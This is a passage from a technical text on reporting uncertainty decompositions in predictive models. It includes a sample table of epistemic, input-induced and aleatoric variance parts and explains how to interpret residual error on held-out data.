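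The evidence for the epistemic part is weaker. Prediction error reflects label ambiguity as well as missing knowledge, because even a perfect model will often be wrong about an ambiguous label. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the size of a training gradient connected to the epistemic head fell from 0.687 to 0.646 when they increased the training data from 25% to 100%. They interpret this as a sign that the uncertainty is reducible, but a gradient is not an uncertainty estimate. A direct test would measure whether the epistemic part itself falls on held-out texts as the training set grows.

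### What to report

A useful report gives each part with the approximation behind it and the tests it passed. It also shows the remainder, the difference between a reference total and the sum of the parts. For the straight-line example with GAPA's shortcut, it might look like this:

| Part | Variance | Approximation | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.10 | Posterior variance at the mean input | Fell to 0.025 with four times as many training points |
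| Input-induced | 0.80 | Squared slope times input variance | Doubled with the input variance |
| Aleatoric | 1.00 | One noise variance for all inputs | Doubled with the noise variance |
| Remainder | 0.02 | Monte Carlo total of 1.92 minus the sum of 1.90 | Doubled with the input variance |

The report should also specify which unknown varies first, because that determines which part includes the interaction. For a deep network, it should specify whether the labels describe where variance enters the final layer or where it originated. The last column should also include failed and omitted tests. For example, if nobody changed the input noise, the entry for the input-induced part should be "not tested".

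Real data provide a second remainder, the average squared error on held-out outcomes minus the average predicted total. If the error in this example were 2.30, the remainder would be 2.30 − 1.90 = 0.40. Of this, 0.02 would come from the shortcut, and the other 0.38 could come from a wrong function, an underestimated sensor error or more noise than the model assumes. A negative remainder would mean that the predicted total is too large, perhaps because two parts count the same variance.

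A noise head trained on the total tends to absorb this second remainder, so the report should include how the noise variance was estimated. If it came from repeated measurements, a large remainder is a useful sign that the model is missing something, but a remainder near zero provides little information about the parts when the variance came from the model's own errors.
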